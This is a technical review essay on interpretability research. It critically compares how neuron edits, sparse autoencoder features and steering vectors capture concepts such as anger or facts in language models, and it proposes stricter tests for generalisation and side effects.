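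On this measure, the synonyms gained 0.30 times as much as "anger" with neuron editing, 0.77 times as much with the SAE feature and 0.98 times as much with the steering vector. Han and colleagues don't calculate these shares, which come from the published averages and are only one way to normalise the results. Measuring gains relative to unrelated words raises the neuron edit's share to 0.53 but doesn't change the order. The steering vector also raised the related words by more than "anger" itself. The SAE edit was much stronger, but the table gives no good reason to think that the SAE captures the concept better than a steering vector does.

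One comparison in the table is nearly fair. Neuron editing and the steering vector raised "anger" by similar amounts, 7.3-fold and 9.2-fold, but neuron editing raised the synonyms 1.8-fold while the steering vector raised them 8.8-fold. Related words changed by factors of 0.99 and 20, respectively. A weak edit therefore cannot by itself explain why the neuron edit spread so little, and this is the best evidence in the table for Han and colleagues' view of neurons.

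The test covers only one prompt and one emotion, and the paper doesn't name the model or layer behind the figures. The prompt describes a pleasant breakfast, which also puts neuron editing at a disadvantage, since multiplying the activation of a nearly inactive neuron changes little.

A single word can also largely determine these averages. Each synonym figure averages 80 probabilities, for four words at 20 steps. For the SAE edit, they add up to about 0.045, so a single step at which "mad" had a 4.5% chance could account for the entire result. "Mad" is the only adjective among the synonyms, and it fits after "You feel" better than "irritation" does. "Angry", which fits best, is not on any of the lists. The antonym figure for the unedited model could likewise come almost entirely from "happy", a word the model wrote.

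The probabilities also depend on what each model has already written. Once a text contains "frustrated", even an unedited model would probably give further angry words a higher probability. The SAE's figures therefore combine the direct effect of the edit with the effect of the frustrated sentence already in the text.

### The earlier dispute over knowledge neurons

Researchers suspected that edited neurons capture patterns of words before this test was run. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) introduced the search that Han and colleagues adapted in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*. They gave sentences such as "The capital of Ireland is ___" to BERT, an older language model that fills in blanks. The search identified about four "knowledge neurons" per fact.

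Setting these neurons to zero reduced the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. When Dai and colleagues instead chose neurons that were highly active, either edit changed the probability by less than 2%.

They also argued that the neurons respond to the fact itself. The neurons for the capital of Ireland were most active on two web sentences that call Dublin the capital, averaging 6.4 and 5.8. Their average was 1.3 on a sentence that only praises Dublin as a destination in Ireland. But both top sentences contain the words "capital and largest city of Ireland", so neurons that detect that phrase would give the same result.

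Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, argued instead that MLP neurons store "token expression patterns", which people can often interpret but don't amount to knowledge. To show this, they ran the same search on grammar, looking in BERT for neurons that help the model choose between singular words ("this", "that") and plural ones ("these", "those"). They found one neuron for the singular and one for the plural.

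They then set the plural neuron to zero and measured the effect on words that had not been used in the search. "Two", "both", "multiple", "several" and "various" all became less likely, and most of the singular words became more likely. By the standard that Han and colleagues later used, this single-neuron edit generalised.

Niu and colleagues disagreed because the word "scattered" also became less likely. English grammar allows "scattered" with a singular noun, as in "scattered rioting", so a neuron for grammatical number shouldn't affect it. They concluded that the neuron reflects which words tend to occur together. But a neuron for the idea of several separate things ought to affect "scattered", just as it ought to affect "various". Whether the result counts for or against the neuron therefore depends on whether the concept being tested is that idea or a rule of grammar, so researchers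 need to choose the concept and its word list before they see the results.

The edits were also weak. Suppressing such neurons measurably shifted the probabilities but reversed the model's choice between singular and plural in at most 5.2% of sentences.

Niu and colleagues introduced two further tests for edited facts and applied them to ROME, which changes the weights of an MLP layer. The first tests symmetry. If an edit moves Canada's capital to Rome, the model should also say that Rome is the capital of Canada. The second tests synonymy. They edited GPT-2 XL to send people with a toothache to a lawyer instead of a dentist, but the model still sent people with "tooth pain" to a dentist. In another test, they changed a person's field, for example from philosophy to linguistics, and checked whether the model would now call that person a linguist. This comes close to testing output generalisation.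 ROME succeeded on 96 to 100% of the statements it edited, but scored much lower on symmetry and synonymy.

These results weaken the claim that the edits change knowledge. They are less informative about single neurons, because ROME doesn't edit neurons one at a time.

Later studies differ on what such neurons do. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*, found that for 77% of facts in Llama-3-8B, different wordings of the same fact led to largely different neurons, which suggests that many of these neurons are tied to a particular wording rather than to the fact. *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025) describes neurons that serve a whole type of fact and work across languages. But two types of fact with little in common can share some of these neurons, which are therefore not specific to either type.

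*Darkness Visible* (2026) goes further than Niu and colleagues, reporting that knowledge neurons don't store facts. In a repeat of the search on 20 prompts in one layer, many of the same neurons were in the top 20 for nearly every prompt, even though the answers varied from "Paris" to "Jupiter". Zeroing the top 20 raised the probability of the right answer by 8 percentage points. According to the paper, these neurons push the model towards common function words, so they influence every answer.

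That result seems odd, because switching off a single neuron with a positive score lowers the right answer's probability. If switching off 20 neurons together raises it, either the neurons interact strongly or the ranking included negative scores. The repeat may also have examined a different kind of neuron, since Dai and colleagues found almost no neurons shared between facts of different types. Still, the result is a reason to be cautious about any edit that changes hundreds of neurons together after finding them one at a time.

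### Single neurons for people and places

The best evidence that a neuron can stand for more than a word comes from a different kind of search. Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, looked for neurons that represent one person, place or organisation. They gave the model prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump", and scored each MLP neuron at the last token of the name:

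S = (average of z)² / (standard deviation of z)

Here z is the neuron's activation, measured in standard deviations from its average on general prompts. The score is high for a neuron that activates strongly and about equally on all the prompts. The score does not depend on which word the model produces next.

In Qwen2.5-7B, the top neuron for Barack Obama stayed the same for most misspellings and variants of his name. Yona and colleagues report similar results for acronyms such as "FBI" and for "Paris" in other languages. A neuron that detected only one string of letters couldn't produce these results.

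They then multiplied the Obama neuron's activation by −3. A score for recalling facts about Obama fell from 1 to 0.12, while the score for Trump stayed at 0.996. Of the 200 neurons they found for 200 names, 131 passed a similar test.

To test whether one neuron was enough to restore the facts, the researchers replaced the name in a question with "X", as in "Who is the spouse of X?". At that position they inserted the average vector for many people and places, then set the neuron to its usual value for the missing name. The right answer was among the model's five most likely next tokens in 63% of cases, compared with 1.8% when they used the neuron for a different name. They counted only questions the model could answer with the real name.

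This is hard to explain as a text pattern in Han and colleagues' sense, because a neuron that only makes one word more likely can't produce a spouse's name in answer to one question and a birthplace in answer to another.

However, the effects were weaker in the six other models, and Yona and colleagues chose popular names and adjusted the strength separately for each one. By their count, a single neuron was enough for only 41 of 79 names. A name is also an easier case than anger, because it refers to one thing, while people can express anger without using any word for it.

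The two kinds of search also find neurons in different layers. Yona and colleagues found the top neuron in the first six layers in 99% of cases. Dai and colleagues, who scored neurons by their effect on an answer word, found most of theirs in the last layers. A search for neurons that make "anger" more likely may well find neurons that do little else. Han and colleagues' result would then hold for the neurons they edited, but not for neurons in general. The search method can't fully explain why features did better, since Han and colleagues also scored features by their effect on the concept word.

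### Features that stand for one word

Some features are text patterns too. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, searched 3.9 million features from six models for ones that respond to a single word and its variants. They took the 20 tokens that activate a feature most and applied three criteria:

- The strongest activation v₁ must stand well above the second strongest v₂, with (v₁ − v₂)/v₁ at least 0.3.
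- At least 60% of the 20 tokens must be forms of the same word.
- The top token must be a complete word, not a fragment.

One feature in GPT-2 Small, for example, is for "follow". Its top tokens include "follows", "followed" and "following". Another covers "climbing", "climbed" and "climber".

Such features are rare by this definition, making up 364 of the 294,912 features across GPT-2 Small's 12 layers, or 0.12%. Cho and colleagues report 1.48% because they divide the count from all 12 layers by the size of one layer's dictionary. Including word fragments raises the count to 4,227, or 1.4% of all features. On the paper's own measure, such features are even rarer in the larger Gemma 2 models.

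In 89% of cases, the token that most activates one of these features is also the token that the feature's direction promotes most, compared with 12% for other features.

Cho and colleagues then tested what happens when they remove such a feature's contribution from the residual stream. They selected features differently for this test, by how closely a feature's direction matches the model's vector for one token. In 178 of 208 tests, each covering one layer of one set of SAEs, removing a feature lowered the logit of its token more than removing comparable features did. Most effects were small. For features that stand for ordinary nouns, the logit dropped by 0.063 on average, which reduces the odds of the word by about 6%. For numbers, the average drop was 0.52, which reduces the odds by about 40%.

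The effect also depends on how the SAE was trained. The token stayed close to its earlier rank for 96 to 98% of features in the two models with LlamaScope SAEs, compared with 62 to 71% in the Gemma 2 models with GemmaScope SAEs.

The claim that SAE features capture concepts is too general, because some features capture only a word and its endings. The anger feature is probably not one of these, at least in Gemma-2-2B. Han and colleagues list five of its strongest activations, which range from 124 to 105. The top two, 124 and 116, differ by only 6%, far below the 30% that Cho and colleagues require. Its varied example sentences, such as the one about Cain's jealousy, also suggest that it responds to much more than the word "anger".

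Many features will lie between a word and a concept, like the "hair" feature that promotes several spellings of one word. Cho and colleagues measured only the feature's own token, so we don't know whether removing the "follow" feature also makes "pursue" less likely.

### A stronger test

A better version of the test would fix the words for each concept before anyone searches for neurons or features. The search could use "anger", but not the words in the final score. This also rules out choosing a feature because amplifying it makes the model repeat a scored word such as "rage". Each list should include the forms that fit the prompt, such as "angry" after "You feel", and the unrelated words should match them in frequency and part of speech. It would also be useful to score words for other emotions. If an anger edit raises "grief" and "terror" as much as "fury", it has probably strengthened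 emotion in general.

All the edited models should then read the same fixed texts, so that none gets credit for its own earlier sentences. For each word, the researcher would calculate Δ, the change in its log probability, and average these changes. Averaging the logarithms stops one likely word such as "mad" from deciding the result. A measure of spread would then be

spread = (Δ synonyms − Δ unrelated) / (Δ "anger" − Δ unrelated)

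The ratio is 0 if the synonyms move no more than "banana" does, and 1 if they move as much as "anger" does. The last row of the ratio table approximates it using Han and colleagues' averages.

The researcher should set the strength of each method so that "anger" gains the same amount, say a factor of 10, and repeat the comparison at a factor of 100. The measure corrects for differences in strength only if the logits change in proportion, so matching the gains is safer. If neuron editing can't reach a factor of 100 without ruining the text, that is a separate weakness worth reporting.

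A spread above 0 isn't enough to show that an edit has found a concept. A transformer calculates the logit of each token by comparing the final residual stream with an output vector for that token. Suppose someone simply adds k times the output vector of "anger" to the final residual stream. Ignoring the scaling that most models apply at the end, the logit of another word then changes by

Δz(word) = k · u(word) · u("anger")

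where u is a token's output vector. This edit uses nothing but the word "anger". Yet "fury" would probably rise, because models tend to give words with similar uses similar output vectors. The spread of this one-word edit is therefore the level that neurons and features have to beat. Editing the same number of random neurons would provide another control.

The test would need dozens of concepts, each with many prompts, including some where the concept fits and some where it doesn't, like the breakfast prompt. The confidence intervals should come from resampling whole concepts, because the 20 steps of one text and the four synonyms of one word are far from independent. A single concept, "anger", isn't enough to calculate a useful interval.

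People should also read the edited models' free-form texts, without knowing which edit produced them, and judge whether each text as a whole is angrier. Word lists can miss anger that is only implied. When Han and colleagues applied the steering vector to the photo-album story, the model wrote about remembered words and "the tone of those words", which suggests a quarrel but contains nothing from the lists. Word lists can also count "fury" and "rage" in a text that repeats them without making sense.

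Han and colleagues' account of neurons would be weakened if, at equal strength, neuron edits spread clearly further than the one-word edit and about as far as feature edits, and readers found the neuron-edited texts just as angry. Their account of features would be in doubt if most feature edits spread no further than the one-word edit.

If neuron edits change only one word for most concepts, while feature edits clearly change more of the concept's other words, that would be evidence against the view that neurons can capture concepts. The evidence would be stronger if the result also held for neurons chosen by consistent activation, as in the search for people and places. If steering vectors change as many of a concept's other words as features do at equal strength, as the anger figures suggest, then an edit can reach those words without an SAE.

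## Testing an edit on new wordings and measuring its side effects

The breakfast prompt could show whether an edit affected other words for anger, but it was only one prompt. An edit also has to work on prompts that weren't used to make it, without changing the model's other abilities.

### Scores from fact editing

The usual scores for this come from fact editing. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022), which introduced ROME, tests each edit in three ways. If an edit moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the tests are whether the model now gives "Rome" a higher probability than "Paris" on the prompt used for the edit, whether it also does so when the prompt is reworded, and whether it still places other Paris landmarks in Paris. Later papers call the three scores reliability, generalisation and locality (or specificity).

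None of these three scores means much alone. A model that answers "Rome" to every question gets full marks on the first two and zero on the third, and a model that the edit didn't change gets the opposite. If the aim is to erase a fact, a misleading result is even more likely, because any damage that stops the model from answering counts as success.

All three need changing when the target is a concept:

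| | Fact: the Eiffel Tower is in Rome | Concept: more anger |
|---|---|---|
| Success | "Rome" on the prompt used for the edit | A rater finds the text angrier on prompts used for the edit |
| New wordings | "Rome" on other versions of the same question | Angrier text in new situations and kinds of writing, such as letters and reviews |
| Specificity | Other landmarks stay where they were | Facts, sums and grammar stay right, and other emotions don't rise too |

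A few rephrasings of a question are a fair test of an edit to a fact about the Eiffel Tower, because every version has the same right answer. There is no comparable set of wordings for testing an edit to a concept like anger, so the score can depend largely on which prompts are chosen.

Specificity is harder still to define. A successful anger edit may change the tone of nearly every sentence, so researchers can't require unrelated text to stay the same, but a recipe written in an angry tone should still list the right ingredients. Researchers therefore have to decide beforehand which changes count as damage, and test related concepts, such as fear, as well as distant topics.

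By these standards, Han and colleagues' editing reliability scores already measure some prompt generalisation, because their test half contained situations they hadn't used to find the units or tune the edits. But all the situations were short scenarios put into a few templates, such as one ending in "You feel", so the scores show that an edit carries over to new situations but not whether it carries over to new kinds of text.

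### Removing the features and neurons behind a fact

*The Knowledge Microscope* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2025) gives the most direct comparison of features and neurons on rephrasings and side effects, using facts known to Gemma-2 2B and 9B. It first removes features or neurons and checks how the models' answers change. The prompts come from ParaRel, a collection of fill-in-the-blank facts such as "The official language of Republic of Ingushetia is", with several wordings for each type of fact.

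They removed every feature whose activation was more than 30% of the highest one. For neurons they used a relative of the knowledge-neuron search and applied a similar threshold. The effect is the share of the right answer's probability that disappears:

ΔProb = (P before − P after) / P before

They did this for SAE features from three places in the model, and also calculated each group's average interpretability score.

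| Units | ΔProb, 2B | ΔProb, 9B | Interpretability, 2B | Interpretability, 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features, residual stream after the MLP | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| Features, residual stream after attention | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| Features, MLP activations | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| MLP neurons | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.13 |

The last two rows are the ones to compare because both kinds of unit come from the same place, and features still do clearly better. Location also matters a lot. In the 2B model, removing features from the stream after attention had slightly less effect than removing neurons.

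Chen and colleagues found that removing only the top feature in the stream after the MLP lowered the answer's probability by about 60%, roughly three times as much as removing only the top neuron. The features' advantage therefore doesn't come only from removing more units.

A more serious problem is how Chen and colleagues removed features. They replaced the model's activation with the SAE's reconstruction minus the chosen features, and compared the result with the original model. The drop therefore includes the effect of the SAE's reconstruction error, which zeroing a neuron does not introduce. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, avoid this by comparing two reconstructions, one with the feature and one without. The size of the error depends on the SAE. Chen and colleagues' main text says they used Google's public Gemma Scope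 SAEs, but an appendix gives training settings for an SAE with a different activation function.

ΔProb also rises with any damage that makes the right answer less likely. In preliminary tests, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, found that removing features that are active on a great deal of text made the output incoherent. A rule that picks the most active features doesn't exclude these. So a large ΔProb shows that the model needs the feature to answer, but the feature may have nothing to do with the particular fact.

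The interpretability scores are unreliable for single units. GPT-4o-mini received the three facts that activated a unit most, then predicted its activation on six others, three of which also activated it strongly. A correlation over six values is very noisy, and strongly activating facts may not reveal a unit's other meanings. Still, features scored much higher than neurons on average, and the gap remained in a one-by-one comparison, where the highest-ranked features scored about 0.7 and the highest-ranked neurons below 0.4.

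### Whether the units stay quiet on other facts

Chen and colleagues also tested whether features stay inactive on unrelated facts. They collected the units associated with five types of fact: the position someone holds, a musician's record label, a place's official language, a person's employer and where something is located. They then ran the model on sets of 2,591 facts, varying the share that belonged to those five types from none to all.

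If the units are specific, their activations should rise with each step. The table gives the size of each rise as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages measured in standard deviations.

| Share of the five types | Features, 2B | Neurons, 2B | Features, 9B | Neurons, 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% to 20% | 1.25 | 2.27 | 0.62 | 2.53 |
| 20% to 40% | 5.29 | 3.14 | 4.77 | 1.33 |
| 40% to 60% | 2.58 | 3.24 | 3.01 | 0.85 |
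| 60% to 80% | 3.04 | −0.13 | 1.31 | 0.41 |
| 80% to 100% | 1.61 | 0.56 | 3.97 | 0.77 |

Feature activations rose at every step, while neuron activations rose more at the first step and then mostly levelled off. Neurons were also active in the set with none of the five types, which Chen and colleagues take as a sign that unrelated facts activate them. Any neuron would show some of this activity, since MLP activations are rarely exactly zero.

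The test also pools all the units and all five types of fact, so a feature that responds to both employers and record labels would do as well as two separate features. The results suggest that the features are more selective as a group, but they can't show that Chen and colleagues are right to read each feature as having a single meaning.

### Erasing private facts

For the editing test, Chen and colleagues invented 1,500 private facts: 500 phone numbers, 500 home addresses and 500 email addresses. Each fact had six wordings, such as "Casey Thompson's phone number is" and "How can I reach Casey Thompson by phone?". They trained the models on these facts, then tried to erase the facts by changing the models' weights. Zeroing activations was unsuitable because it would have to be repeated every time the model ran.

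For a neuron, the change is simple. They set its whole column in W_down to zero, so the neuron can no longer add anything to the residual stream. A feature has no weights of its own in the model, so they needed a way to get from the feature to some weights. Chen and colleagues called their method FeatureEdit in the preprint and mostly FeatureErase in the published paper. It works like this:

1. Switch on one feature at strength 1, with every other feature at zero, and pass this through the SAE's decoder. The result is the feature's direction h, with one number for each neuron in the MLP.
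2. Mark every neuron whose number is above 0.1 or below −0.1.
3. Set weights in the marked neurons' columns of W_down to zero.

In the two-neuron layer used earlier, the anger direction was (0.5, 0.87), so this method would mark both neurons. Zeroing both columns would remove anger, but also taxes and Korean text. In a real layer, with thousands of neurons, a feature may involve only a few, and zeroing just some of the weights in each column may limit the side effects. But a weight in W_down isn't specific to one feature, so editing the weights can lose the separation that the SAE achieves. Chen and colleagues themselves call the mapping suboptimal.

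The paper describes FeatureEdit as zeroing only selected weights in a column, while neuron editing zeroes all of them, so the two methods differ in more than whether they use features or neurons. The formula that marks positions also uses the feature's number as a row number, although the 2B model's SAE has 36,864 features per layer, far more than W_down has rows. The last formula drops the row number and, taken literally, zeroes the whole column. In that case, FeatureEdit would differ from neuron editing only in how it chooses the neurons.

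It is also unclear which features the experiment used. The paper describes them as coming from the residual stream after the MLP, but it lists as a limitation that the method doesn't work with SAEs trained on the residual stream.

| | Features, 2B | Neurons, 2B | Features, 9B | Neurons, 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private fact erased | 0.81 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| Also erased on rephrasings | 0.77 | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.20 |
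| Unrelated questions answered correctly | 0.60 | 0.19 | 0.65 | 0.20 |
| Change in perplexity | 0.128 | 0.366 | 0.082 | 0.234 |

These are the values in the paper's charts. Its text rounds them to about 0.8 against 0.65 for erasure, 0.7 against 0.25 for rephrasings and 0.7 against 0.2 for unrelated questions. (The perplexity formula as printed would be positive if perplexity fell, so its sign is presumably reversed.)

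Feature edits kept about 95% of their success when the wording changed, but neuron edits kept only 35 to 40%. Someone could get most of the "erased" phone numbers back from the neuron-edited model by rewording the question. This fits the group's earlier finding that different wordings of a fact often involve different neurons.

The scores for unrelated questions are harder to believe. The neuron-edited 2B model got 81% of them wrong, yet it still gave the private fact for 75% of the rephrasings. An edit that does that much general damage should have destroyed more of the private facts as well. Perhaps the model got many of the unrelated questions wrong before the edit, or the extra training had made the private facts unusually robust. Chen and colleagues don't give the unedited model's scores, so we can't check either explanation.

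The missing baseline affects the features' results too. The feature-edited 2B model failed on 40% of the unrelated questions. If the edit caused most of those failures, some of the 77% erasure on rephrasings probably came from general damage rather than the removal of a fact. The researchers could have zeroed the same number of randomly chosen weights and asked the same questions to separate the two effects.

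Features beat neurons by large margins on every score in this experiment, but it compares two complete editing methods rather than features and neurons alone. It also concerns phone numbers and addresses, for which a fixed string is the right answer, so even a perfect result would be little evidence of whether an anger feature works in a complaint letter.

### Letting people choose which features to remove

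An older experiment deals more directly with concepts and tests generalisation more strictly. In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), Marks, Rager and colleagues trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses using a language model's activations on short biographies. In the training data, all the professors were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier could do well by detecting gender alone. The test data included men and women in both professions, so gender no longer helped.

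The researchers found the SAE features that most influenced the classifier. A person then looked at what activated each one and removed those that seemed to be about gender. With Pythia-70M, a very small model, this raised accuracy on the balanced test data from about 62% to about 88%. Retraining the classifier after the removal raised accuracy to about 93%, as good as a classifier trained on balanced data.

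The researchers used the balanced data, which the person choosing features didn't have, to pick the neurons that contributed most to detecting gender. Accuracy rose to only about 75%. However, their "neurons" were coordinates of layer outputs and of the residual stream, not MLP activations, so this was a weak baseline.

The experiment is still evidence that people could recognise a concept in the features, and that removing those features changed the classifier's behaviour on new data as they expected. The suppression results on labelled text in Gemma-2-2B are similar evidence, although they too compare features with residual-stream coordinates.

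Later tests have made such successes harder to interpret. Hoang and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Korznikov and colleagues in which SAEs with frozen random encoders and decoders did about as well as fully trained ones at causal editing. If this result holds widely, an edit through an SAE can succeed even when the SAE has learned little about the model. Hoang and colleagues also cite studies in which simpler methods often steered models better than SAE features.

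### Whether one feature has the same effect in every context

An edit that works on average can still do nothing, or even backfire, on some prompts. Hoang and colleagues cite earlier work which found that steering sometimes pushes the output in the opposite direction to the one intended, so they tested how consistent a single feature's effect is. They used three kinds of SAE, each with about 65,000 features, on the residual stream after layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B.

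Their method removes the same feature in many contexts c, up to 64 per feature, and records how every logit changes:

Δ(c) = logits without the feature − logits with it

Each Δ is a long list of numbers, one for each token in the vocabulary. Dividing it by its length leaves only its direction v. The simplest measure of consistency is then the average similarity between all pairs of directions:

C = average of v(c) · v(c′) over all pairs of different contexts

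C is 1 if removing the feature always shifts the logits in the same proportions, whatever the size of the shift. Suppose removing a feature lowers only the logit for "France" in two contexts and only the logit for "Paris" in a third. The first two directions are identical and the third is at right angles to both, so the three pairwise similarities are 1, 0 and 0, and their mean, C, is 0.33.

If C was too low, they looked for other patterns, such as whether all the effects lay within a few shared directions. They applied this to features that an automatic search had selected for controlling which country the model assigns to a city.

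| | ReLU SAE | TopK SAE | Matryoshka SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features with enough data | 7,715 | 1,167 | 1,750 |
| One consistent direction | 5 | 14 | 6 |
| Some low-dimensional pattern | 14.0% | 36.3% | 30.3% |
| No clear pattern | 86% | 62% | 69% |

At most about 1% of these features therefore show a single consistent direction. The percentages for features without a clear pattern combine Hoang and colleagues' categories for diffuse effects and for effects that fit none of their definitions.

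Of 239 selected features that help with operations such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt, only three had one consistent direction. A copying feature should affect "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another, so its effect on the logits has to vary. In one task, the model had to spot certain trigger words and give the label that the prompt assigned to them. Removing nine TopK features together still cut its accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine other, similarly active features left it at 93.6% on average.

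The same reasoning applies to concepts, which limits what the study can show about editing them. A good anger feature might promote "shouted" in a story and "unacceptable" in a complaint, so its C would be low even though it represented anger in both. Consistent logits are evidence that a feature promotes certain words, which is closer to what Han and colleagues call a text pattern than to what they call a concept.

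Many of the features may also have little to do with countries, because the search selected 12,900 from the ReLU SAE, about a fifth of its dictionary. Layer 12 of 26 is also early enough that many later layers can change an edit's effect. Hoang and colleagues did not test neurons, so neurons could be just as inconsistent or worse.

### Judging the answer instead of the words

Deng and colleagues tested consistency by checking whether the model's answer changed as it should. They used Gemma 2 2B with an SAE at every layer, and edited groups of features that work together instead of single features. To find these groups, they took the strongest features in each layer and linked pairs in neighbouring layers if their activations over the tokens of a prompt had a correlation above 0.9. They dropped features active on more than 1% of ordinary text. The remaining features formed separate clusters,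 which they call components.

The prompts used to find components gave examples, such as "The capital city of Peru is Lima", before asking about another country. The components with the largest effect for China were the same whether the prompt asked about its capital or its currency. The component for "language" was nearly the same for China and Nigeria.

They then tested the edits with a different kind of prompt, a direct question with no examples. To change the concept, they switched off the China component and strengthened the Nigeria one, so that the model should answer "Abuja" when asked for China's capital. They could also change the relation, for example from capital to language, or change both at once.

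| Task | Concept changed | Relation changed | Both changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about countries | 96% | 93% | 90% |
| The same, with single features | 83% | 83% | 75% |
| Translating words | 75% | 98% | 64% |
| Transforming verbs | 48% | 23% | 19% |

For countries, the edits carried over very well to the new wording, and even editing a single feature usually worked. This is compatible with consistent directions being rare, because turning "Beijing" into "Abuja" requires different changes to the logits than turning "yuan" into "naira". Both changes follow from replacing China with Nigeria, so an edit that produces both is good evidence that it reached the concept.

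The groups beat single features by 10 to 15 points, which fits the earlier picture of a concept split over several features. But the groups also contained features from many layers, so editing them changed more of the model. A random group of the same size, or several features from one layer, would have been a useful comparison.

The result depends on the type of concept, as the verbs show. Changing the requested relation to "synonym", "antonym" or "past tense" never worked, and for verbs Deng and colleagues used components found separately for each prompt because this gave the best results. They also chose components by hand, partly by checking that removing them changed the output sensibly. They couldn't rely on written descriptions, because none of those for the components from prompts about Spain mentioned Spain, and some components for the word "beautiful" included features about Scotland.

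They measured side effects by removing components for one task and testing the others. The unedited model answered every question correctly.

| Components removed | Countries | Translation | Verbs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries | 100% | 93% | 100% |
| Translation | 100% | 83% | 100% |
| Verbs | 73% | 64% | 63% |

When the questions come from the same task as the removed components, they are about other items. Removing what the model uses for one country left its answers about other countries intact, but removing a verb component made it lose more than a quarter of its correct answers about countries. The least effective edits were also the least specific, so the components they removed probably didn't represent the verbs well.

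### What the edits cost in general ability

Han and colleagues tested the edits for side effects on five standard multiple-choice benchmarks: ARC (science questions), HellaSwag (choosing how an everyday scene continues), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and Winogrande (working out what a pronoun refers to). They concluded that the edits rarely harm general ability and sometimes improve it slightly.

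On Llama-3-8B, the average score rose after every edit, but nearly all of the gain came from HellaSwag, where the unedited model scored 0.602 and the edited ones scored between 0.749 and 0.790. It's hard to see why an emotion edit would help a model so much with everyday scenes, and on Gemma-2-2B no edit raised the HellaSwag score by even half a point.

The unedited Llama model probably got its score under different rules. Researchers report HellaSwag both with and without a correction for the length of the answers, and the choice can easily make a difference of this size. Han and colleagues don't discuss the jump. Leaving HellaSwag out and averaging the other four gives a different picture:

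| | Llama, all five | Llama, without HellaSwag | Gemma, all five | Gemma, without HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.634 | 0.642 | 0.616 | 0.587 |
| Neuron editing | 0.665 | 0.635 | 0.614 | 0.586 |
| SAE feature | 0.643 | 0.616 | 0.607 | 0.577 |
| Steering vector | 0.655 | 0.631 | 0.604 | 0.578 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.666 | 0.635 | 0.612 | 0.581 |

Every edit now lowers the average benchmark score, and the SAE edit lowers it most in both models, by 2.6 points in Llama and 1.0 in Gemma. In Llama, the SAE edit lowers Winogrande by 5.8 points and ARC by 4.3 but barely lowers MMLU. The steering vector lowers the average only slightly, but it lowers ARC by 7.2 points and raises TruthfulQA by 4.4.

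Part of the drop in benchmark scores under the SAE edit may come from the SAE's reconstruction, which replaces the original residual stream throughout. Running the benchmarks with the SAE in place but no feature changed would measure that part.

Neuron editing did the least damage, but it raised the emotion in fewer than half of the test cases in these layers, and a weak edit will look specific because it changes little. The comparison is fairer in Gemma, where neuron editing and the steering vector worked about equally often, in 48% and 47% of cases. Neuron editing lost 0.1 points there and the steering vector lost 0.9. This slightly favours neurons, though a success rate near 50% may be no better than chance on this test.

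Multiple-choice benchmarks also don't measure whether an edit makes a concept appear where it doesn't fit, which is the side effect a user would notice first. In the photo-album story, the anger feature made the narrator angry although nothing in the prompt called for it. Han and colleagues' method scores this output higher because the text became angrier, but someone who wanted the model to express anger only where it fits would count it as a failure of specificity.

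## Comparing features with neurons on equal terms

Many of the comparisons so far changed other things besides swapping neurons for features. Han and colleagues rescaled hundreds of MLP neurons but set a single residual-stream feature to a constant, and FeatureEdit may have zeroed only some of the weights that neuron editing zeroed. When features do better in such a comparison, the cause could be the features themselves or the other differences in method.

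### What has to be the same

A comparison isolates the kind of unit only if it holds four other things equal:

- the activations, so that the neurons of an MLP layer compete with an SAE trained on those same neurons
- the number of units that the edit changes
- the labelled data, so that if 100 angry sentences pick the neurons, the same 100 pick the feature
- the edit strength, set so that each edit raises anger equally before anyone compares the damage

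Feature edits also shouldn't pay for the SAE's reconstruction error. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, use an existing fix, which adds the error back after the edit. If feature k has activation c and the edit sets it to C, the reconstruction cancels out and the result is

h → h + (C − c) · W₂,ₖ

This is a steering vector along the feature's direction, with a size that depends on how active the feature already is.

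The number of units matters because a feature's direction usually combines several neurons. Suppose angry text sets four neurons to 1 each, and an SAE has a feature that is active only when all four are. In layer A, the four neurons respond only to anger. In layer B, each also responds to one other topic, such as taxes.

| Edit to remove anger | Anger removed | Topics damaged in layer A | Topics damaged in layer B |
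|---|---|---|---|
| Zero one neuron | 25% | 0 | 1 |
| Zero all four neurons | 100% | 0 | 4 |
| Zero the feature | 100% | 0 | 0 |

Comparing the feature with the best single neuron gives 100% against 25% in both layers. In layer A, the feature scores higher only because a single neuron is the wrong comparison. The four neurons together perform exactly as well as the feature, so the SAE's only contribution is to show that they belong together. In layer B, the feature has a real advantage, but the researcher can see this only by also testing the four neurons as a group. Chen and colleagues found that removing the top feature had about three times the effect of removing the top neuron, which could happen in either kind of layer.

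### Swapping one fact between two inputs

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, part of which meets most of these conditions. It tests whether a set of units carries a particular variable, such as the continent a city is on, by swapping the variable's value between two inputs:

1. Run the model on a text that mentions Tokyo and record the values of the chosen units.
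2. Run it on "Paris is on the continent of", but set those units to the values from the Tokyo text.
3. Check whether the answer changes from "Europe" to "Asia".
4. Ask about the country or language of Paris with the same swap in place, and check that those answers stay the same.

The score is the share of cases in which the model gives the answer it should after the swap. The edit strength doesn't need tuning, because the units take values that the model produced on another text. Using these values also avoids pushing the model into states it never normally reaches.

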